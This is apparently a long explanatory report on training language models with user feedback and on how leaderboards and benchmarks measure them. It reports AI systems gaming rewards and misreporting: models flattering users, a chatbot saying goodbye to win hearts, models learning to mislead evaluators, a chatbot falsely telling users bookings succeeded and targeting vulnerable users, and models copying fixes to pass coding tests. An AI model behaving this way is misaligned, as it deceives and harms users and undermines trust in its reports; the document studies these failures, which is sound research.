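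In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 preferences, and the formula closely fitted the growth in peak quality. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some settings, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root in the formula. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model, and the formula has yet to be tested with human preferences or with a model in training.

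A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained LLM judges to compare short stories, then used their verdicts to train other models to write stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched settings, the models trained with the quick judges' verdicts reached higher peak ratings.

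In one run with a reasoning judge, the writing model's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual scale for such ratings, the highest-rated version would beat the final one in about 85 per cent of comparisons. By the end, a model trained by the same kind of judge without special preparation had a higher rating, 542.

These ratings come from a larger model trained on Reddit votes, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, the fixed pairs contained stories by people, while the judges scored stories from a model that kept changing in response to their scores. A developer can't assume that a judge that is accurate on people's stories will also be accurate on the model's.

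### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Meta ran a similar experiment on real users. Han and colleagues trained their classifier on a million examples to predict love reactions, the hearts that users occasionally give a response. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score learned from annotators and 0.3 on a safety score, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

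| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. The interval for the larger increase is 18.7 to 37.4 per cent.

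Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent. Those percentages depend on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary, so the differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points are more informative. If the scores are on the reward model's original scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's response about 56 per cent of the time. That is a noticeable loss, but it is a reward model's prediction, and users did not rate helpfulness themselves.

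Training rewarded farewells because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the model is also likely to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. A farewell therefore helped the classifier predict hearts, but the chatbot could learn to say goodbye without first having a pleasant conversation. In one case, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, it answered line after line of gibberish with "Bye!"

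Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A question such as "How can I help you further?" keeps the conversation open, so users rarely give a heart at that point.

But farewells can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. At the highest weight, an extra 2.1 per cent of responses contained "bye". Even if each was twice as likely as average to get a heart, the total would rise by only about 2 per cent. Most of the 28 per cent increase must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The goodbyes were an obvious fault, but nobody can tell from the number of hearts how much of the extra cheerfulness helped users.

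Before this training, the classifier had seemed very reliable because its scores closely tracked live reaction rates across earlier updates. But Meta had not trained any of those models directly to win heart reactions. The classifier was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, which matters more when it determines what the chatbot learns than when it only forecasts reactions.

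### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised a problem by Sunday, 27 April, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

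In its first post on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post, on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

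A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering response 0.3 points below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. If only the main signal is used, training favours the frank response. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbs signal 0.4, the flattering response scores 0.02 points higher overall (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3), even though the main signal still has more weight.

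OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It named a combination of causes but published no measurement of their separate effects. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, since users tend to approve of agreement, but we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from it. OpenAI also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happens in general.

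The checks before release missed the sycophancy for different reasons. Results from the offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that test relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of evidence used in training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault that users reward.

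Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for stopping a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In the first post, it had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback.

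Later figures suggest an improvement. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-collecting site Wizwand, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. Another Wizwand page, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, reports that sycophancy with the main GPT-5 model was down 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. Wizwand is a second-hand source, though the online figures presumably come from OpenAI, since only OpenAI could run such a test. The model, its training and the tests had all changed since April, so the figures can't show which remedy worked.

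The problem persists elsewhere. In May 2026, Willison quoted Anthropic's finding that Claude had behaved sycophantically in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, two subjects Anthropic described as exceptions. The percentages don't show whether training on approval caused the behaviour.

### Can training teach a model to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human feedback made a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers were right. This is more serious than flattery, which may be harmless if the user sees through it.

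They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people checking code had tended to write a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators then judged answers and programs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

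| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

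These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

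The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the study still suggests that people can miss such errors, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary training produces them. The corrected experiment covers only one of the three set-ups, so the results from the other two remain doubtful but have not been disproved.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found manipulation in simulations where language models played a chatbot's users. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, they approved or disapproved, and the researchers trained it on their reactions with Kahneman-Tversky optimization. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training.

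In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, people with a harmful habit gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged it, and the chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

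The researchers had designed the users to reward bad behaviour, so it is not very surprising that the chatbot learned it. The more important result is that when only 2 per cent of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and behaved properly with everyone else.

Suppose each user's approval is worth 1 and disapproval −1. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.96, because 98 per cent approve and 2 per cent disapprove. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and give each the answers it approves of averages 1. The gain is small, but nothing in the reward penalizes this behaviour. In the main version of the experiment, the simulated users' descriptions made it clear who was gullible, but the researchers got similar results with other cues.

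Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with that share of vulnerable users.

The experiment used simulated users, so it is only weak evidence of how often this would happen with real ones. It does show that fresh feedback can't prevent every problem. The simulated users judged the chatbot's current responses in every round, and there was no reward model to go out of date, so the problem came from what those users approved of.

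### What could keep the score honest?

Collecting new comparisons as the chatbot changes is a sensible way to correct errors in a reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this *k* times during training would add β × d × log *k* to the true score if their curve held in each round, but they did not test this. Williams and colleagues' simulations suggest that new comparisons would do little about errors that people themselves make.

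**Several reward signals.** A second reward signal helps if it is right where the first is wrong. Meta's safety and helpfulness scores probably limited the damage from training for hearts, but the company did not test a version without them. It also applied each score to a separate set of prompts, so on the prompts used for hearts, the chatbot apparently lost no helpfulness reward for an unnecessary goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response is also helpful enough. This should prevent charming but useless answers from being rewarded, but they left it for future work.

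Williams and colleagues found that mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter didn't catch.

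**A cap on the weight.** Meta has the most direct evidence for a cap, because its versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the loss of helpfulness from 0.25 to 0.07 points and kept about a third of the extra hearts. The researchers saw no repeated goodbyes at the lower weight, but "bye" was still almost three times as common as in the original model. The right weight also depends on the other signals, as the GPT-4o update showed, so developers have to check it again whenever one of those signals changes.

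Limiting how far the model moves from its starting point is a similar remedy. Gao's and Aouad's results both support it, but neither experiment used human raters. To stop when quality peaks, a developer also needs a measure of quality other than the score being optimized.

**Delayed ratings** should help when the consequences become clear later, as with the failed bookings, but none of these studies trained a model on such ratings. They would help less when the user never discovers that a belief is false.

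**Long-term outcomes.** OpenAI promised to emphasize long-term satisfaction, but its posts don't define it or give evidence that rewarding it reduces flattery. Retention is a doubtful substitute because Cheng's participants wanted to return to a model that flattered them. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is much harder to predict from a response than a heart reaction is. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether using longer conversations reduces or increases manipulation. They expect manipulation to become more effective as such training improves.

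The GPT-4o update is a good argument for tests that can block a release. Testers had doubts about the update, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have backed them up. GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores are consistent with such tests helping. But a general test can give false reassurance. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, adding safety data to the training improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests even where it did little to reduce the harm.

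A better test would use conversations like those in training, include the people most likely to reward bad advice, and judge the responses by something other than their approval. Language models could detect the overt encouragement of harmful habits in Williams and colleagues' simulations but often missed the subtler steering in the booking conversations. An outside evaluator would need the company's cooperation to get conversations like those used in training.

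## What a leaderboard of user votes measures

Meta and OpenAI measured approval among their own users, and outsiders know only what the companies chose to publish. Arena offers a public measure through a website where anyone can put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026, according to Arena's news page.

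Arena's founders incorporated it as a private company in April 2025 (The Next Web, 2026). In June 2026 it had more than 10 million visitors a month and had collected 82 million votes, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. Its investors include venture capital firms and the University of California's investment arm. In October 2026 they valued it at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*. Arena makes money by selling evaluations to AI companies. It works with OpenAI, Google and xAI (LMArena, 2026), whose models it also ranks.

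### From a vote to a rating

A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Votes cast after that don't count. The site picks a new pair of models for the next vote.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, as developers do for reward models, except that the score belongs to a whole model rather than to a single response. The fit finds the set of ratings that best predicts all the votes together. On the usual scale for such ratings, the predicted chance that A beats B is

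P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64 per cent of votes between the two. A lead of 10 points means 51.4 per cent, which nobody would notice in daily use.

A plain win rate would underrate models that happened to meet strong opponents. The Bradley-Terry fit adjusts for opponents' strength, and it can also compare models that have never met. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should beat C 76 per cent of the time. This only works if a single number can describe how strong a model is.

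The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fitted several rating systems to some of the votes and used each to predict the rest. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a system from e-sports, was more consistent when those numbers were uneven. Arena shows some models more often than others but reweights the votes to compensate.

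Ratings are also uncertain because each vote between well-matched models is close to a coin toss. After 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 11 rating points. Because of this uncertainty, Arena now shows a range of possible ranks next to each model's rank. In sample results published with LMArena's ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, OpenAI's o3 was 18 points above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five models between them. That gap means o3 would win 52.6 per cent of votes between the two.

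A model's rating estimates the chance that visitors to this site prefer its answer to another model's on the prompts they choose to bring. More votes make that estimate more precise, but they don't change what it measures. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patient records needs different information, as does a teacher whose pupils ask about medieval poetry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most long documents.

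Singh and colleagues carried out the most detailed outside study of the site, covering 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian could therefore have gained on its rivals without being changed.

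A model that the site has stopped showing can't gain or lose in this way, because its rating depends on old prompts. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, though Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. The researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task, using win rates they chose themselves. One model beat another 90 per cent of the time on the first task but only 20 per cent on the second. Retiring a model halfway through changed the order of the others. This shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's.

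### Length and formatting

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, describes how it corrects for style. The correction adds four measurements to the Bradley-Terry fit: the difference between the two answers in length, and in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. If *β* stands for a model's rating on the natural-logarithm scale, *z* for the differences in style and *γ* for their weights, then

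P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4)

The fit estimates the ratings and the weights together. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, length gets a positive weight, and wins raise a wordy model's rating less.

Each difference is divided by the total for both answers. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 (20/1,020) between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 (20/60) between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. After putting the four measurements on a common scale, LMSYS found a weight of 0.249 for length and 0.031 or less for each of the others. One unit of extra length on that scale raises an even chance of winning to about 56 per cent.

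The correction moved some models a long way in August 2024.

| Model | Rank from votes alone | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Small models with attractive answers fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's models, which gave plainer answers, rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. The leading model stayed first on both lists.

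The corrected ranking estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. It isn't always the better ranking. LMSYS points out that when an answer is long because it explains its reasoning, the correction takes away credit the model deserves. The correction can also miss features that please voters without making the answer better. Arena later added emoji count and emotional tone to the correction, but it would still not adjust for flattery in plain prose. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials, which could show how much voters care about length when the substance is the same.

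### Testing many versions in private

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. A company can see the results, choose which version to release, and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues collected votes between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

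Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates quality, even if the versions are equally good, because some versions score higher by luck. Suppose a company tests ten identical versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which requires about 1,200 votes. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top-rated version will appear about 15 points better than it is. The average exaggeration is about 20 points with 27 versions and zero with one.

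Singh's team tried this by submitting the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. LMArena is right about the noise, since two identical copies with intervals that wide would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that can publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

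The size of the benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers chose, so the gain depended on that choice. LMArena's own simulation, with 50 identical versions and 3,000 votes for each, gave a gain of 11 points. The arithmetic used above gives about 14 for the same case, so LMArena's estimate is believable.

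LMArena also argued that the error disappears as new votes arrive. If the lucky version had 1,200 votes when the company chose it and then gets 3,600 more, an error of 15 points shrinks to about 4. This argument is good for the long-run rating but weaker for the rating on the day of release, when a new model gets most of its publicity, because LMArena used to announce a rating after 2,000 votes, including those from private testing.

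Private testing also gives an advantage that new votes don't remove, because some versions really are better than others. If the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will be about 31 points above the average and will keep that lead as new votes come in. The Cohere team also submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on different benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them, although noise could account for some of that gap.

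LMArena believes a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable as long as the version that visitors like best is also the best for other users. Otherwise, a company that picks the highest-scoring of several versions is doing best-of-*n* sampling with whole models, and, as with a reward model, this also selects for errors in the score. A company with only one entry can't do this. LMArena responded that anyone may submit as many versions as the site has room for, that larger companies submit more because they build more, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

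When the paper appeared, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because it lets companies test dozens of models and drop all but the highest-scoring one. He added that the unpublished scores would have helped people see how good the companies are at building useful models.

### Training on what visitors ask

Companies also get prompts from Arena. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends to the model, whereas one whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20 per cent of the data involving its model. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from how many votes involved its models. OpenAI had 20.4 per cent and Google 19.2 per cent. The 83 models with downloadable parameters together had 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models had 8.9 per cent.

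LMArena complained that the paper undercounted open models, which made up 40.9 per cent by LMArena's figures. The two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open, since the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6 per cent. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34 per cent of votes, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for Reka, a small company. Companies also collect more data when they test more private versions. When the Cohere team tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

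To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each version received the same amount of training, but Arena conversations made up none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the examples. They then used GPT-4o to judge each version's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

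| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent in relative terms. LMArena replied that this is not evidence about its leaderboard, because an LLM judge scored answers to a fixed set of prompts and no visitors voted. The objection is fair as applied to the exact figure, but some of the gain would probably carry over to votes, because the prompts came from the site and the paper cites a correlation of 98.6 per cent between ArenaHard and Arena's own rankings.

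Singh's team interpreted the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one test rather than a general skill. The evidence for this is weaker, because a model could get much better at chatting with people without improving on multiple-choice questions. Testing the three versions on prompts from another chatbot's users, such as those in WildChat, would show whether the gain was specific to Arena's visitors.

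Many of the questions that arrive on the site each day repeat earlier ones, which makes the test easier to prepare for. Among about 197,000 prompts that Cohere received from the site between November 2024 and April 2025, roughly a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. Of the prompts from December, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) says that developers had already begun fine-tuning on the site's published chats to raise their scores, and gives Google's Gemma models as an example.

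### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The ranked model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one Meta had released for download.

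Arena's operators said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta had customized the ranked version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, added the released version to the site and promised to tighten their rules. In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells expert ratings, the ranked version of Maverick was asked what time it was and replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not answer the question.

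The votes were probably sound, and visitors did like the experimental version. In the sample results mentioned earlier, it was 12 points behind o3, close enough to win about 48 per cent of the votes between the two. The rating misled people because they couldn't get the model it described, and because many mistook a measure of appeal for a measure of general ability.

After *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out at the end of that month, LMArena agreed to state openly that every company may test several versions and to mark retired models. It also agreed that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the new model's score as provisional until 2,000 further votes had come in. As of October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* apply the provisional label regardless of how many versions the company tested, but they still fall short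 of what Singh and colleagues asked for.

| Recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private results to the company and removes the model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
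| Show models according to how uncertain their ratings are | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and visitors' experience |
| List all retired models | Adopted; the public list dates from June 2025 |

The Maverick episode also seems to have influenced Arena's rules. A company that wants its score published before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allowed companies to choose a system prompt for the model on the site, which could make it behave differently there than elsewhere. The October text no longer includes that permission.

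The October rules deal fairly well with lucky scores and swapped models, but they do little to stop companies from tuning a model to the taste of Arena's visitors. The rules still allow private testing, and Arena gives companies the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models.

### Do the votes agree with experts?

The founders' 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena found that visitors' votes agreed well with expert ratings, as AI Engineer notes. But Surge AI's staff later reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one case, visitors had preferred an answer that made up a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*.

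If every vote named a winner, tossing a coin would have produced about 50 per cent disagreement, so Surge's figure of 52 per cent implies that visitors' votes predicted its experts' opinions no better than chance. That is hard to believe of a typical sample. Experts also disagree with each other, about 29 per cent of the time in the comparisons of research reports by Lv and colleagues. Surge may have looked at unusually close contests, or counted ties as disagreements. It also has a commercial interest in showing that amateurs judge badly. The 52 per cent is therefore poor evidence of how often voters reward false statements, though Surge's examples are good evidence that they sometimes do.

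A ranking can be right even when single votes are unreliable, because random mistakes cancel out over thousands of votes, but tastes that voters share do not cancel out. Suppose model A answers 90 per cent of prompts correctly and model B 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, voters choose the right answer 70 per cent of the time. When both are right or both are wrong, voters choose B 60 per cent of the time because they like its style. B then gets 55 per cent of the votes and leads by 38 rating points, although it makes twice as many mistakes as A.

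Style distorts the ranking more as models improve. If A is right 99 per cent of the time and B 98 per cent, B still makes twice as many mistakes, but B's lead grows to 67 points because style decides nearly every vote. An agreement rate measured in 2024, when models made more obvious errors, may therefore be too high for the models of 2026.

Using experts instead of visitors brings other problems. Bansal and Maini point out that companies such as Scale AI both sell training data to model developers and rank the developers' models. To test whether this could bias rankings even without cheating, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play two such companies. Each wrote training answers for its own copy of a small model, then judged both copies. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that copy 49.3 per cent of the time. Human experts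 may be less partial than language models, but people who write training data and later judge the results could well favour answers that reflect their own habits.

Scale AI has since started a ranking that is also based on ordinary users' votes. It corrects for how long an answer takes to load, as well as for length and formatting, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. In September 2025 it ranked GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. A close match with Arena would show that the two groups of voters have similar tastes, but it would give little evidence of which model is more often right.

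User votes can miss a model's false claim to have finished a task, because a visitor who sees only a confident message that the work is done would have no reason to vote against it. Somebody has to check what the models did, and Arena has begun to publish such checks. One tested over 80 models on questions with nonsensical premises, and the share they clearly objected to ranged from 2 to 91 per cent. In October 2026, Arena added an alignment ranking, which covers actions the user didn't authorize and false claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary version, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

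## What benchmarks with reference answers and judges measure

Arena's visitors bring their own questions, so each model is tested on a somewhat different set. A benchmark gives every model the same prompts and scores the responses by the same rule. A score of 80 per cent means that a particular version of a model, with particular instructions and tools, passed 80 per cent of the items under that rule.

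People usually want to know how well a model handles a whole class of questions, such as tax questions. If the benchmark items were a random sample of that class, a score of 80 per cent on 500 items would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. But benchmark items are seldom a random sample, because benchmark designers have to choose tasks they know how to score.

### Expert questions with an answer key

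A program can score an answer to the tax question by looking for the figure 6,000, but many ordinary requests can't be scored this way. If a user asks whether to take a second job, the best advice depends on her circumstances, and two good advisers may disagree. A benchmark's author can give a vague request a single right answer only by making the request more specific. In a long conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last response, so nobody can write the later questions and their answers in advance.

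FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, has a typical answer format. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, but every answer must be something a program can compare with the reference answer, so an original proof gets no points by itself.

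In programming, the answer key is usually a set of software tests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that such benchmarks either reject valid alternative solutions or describe the task in unnatural detail. Cursor built its own benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' working sessions. Its median task description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks the company examined. In one task, an engineer complains in a couple of lines that a program reports failure even though its later attempts succeeded, and asks the model to look at the logs and fix it. The fault is in a separate tool that translates the code.

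### When the key is wrong

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older coding benchmark. Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue that programmers reported and resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model sees the report and the old code. It passes if its fix satisfies the tests that came with the original fix and doesn't break anything else. Three experts reviewed each problem before release.

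OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details missing from the description. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used another name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

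OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4 per cent), while experienced engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside programmer who audited the set judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are close to that, at 23 and 25 per cent, if they exclude tasks whose main fault was that the tests were too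 easy to pass.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the engineers were right, only 65.9 per cent of the tasks were sound, so at least 14.4 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Tests that were too easy account for at most 9.4 of those points, so at least 5 came from tasks that the engineers considered too strict, vague or misleading. The models may have guessed what the tests required, or the engineers may have judged the tasks too harshly. Some models had also copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes, and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after discovering this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

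Experts writing new questions make mistakes too. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent of the original 350. Of the 50 hardest problems, 38 per cent were corrected or removed.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), correcting these errors raised every model's score but left the models in a similar order. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

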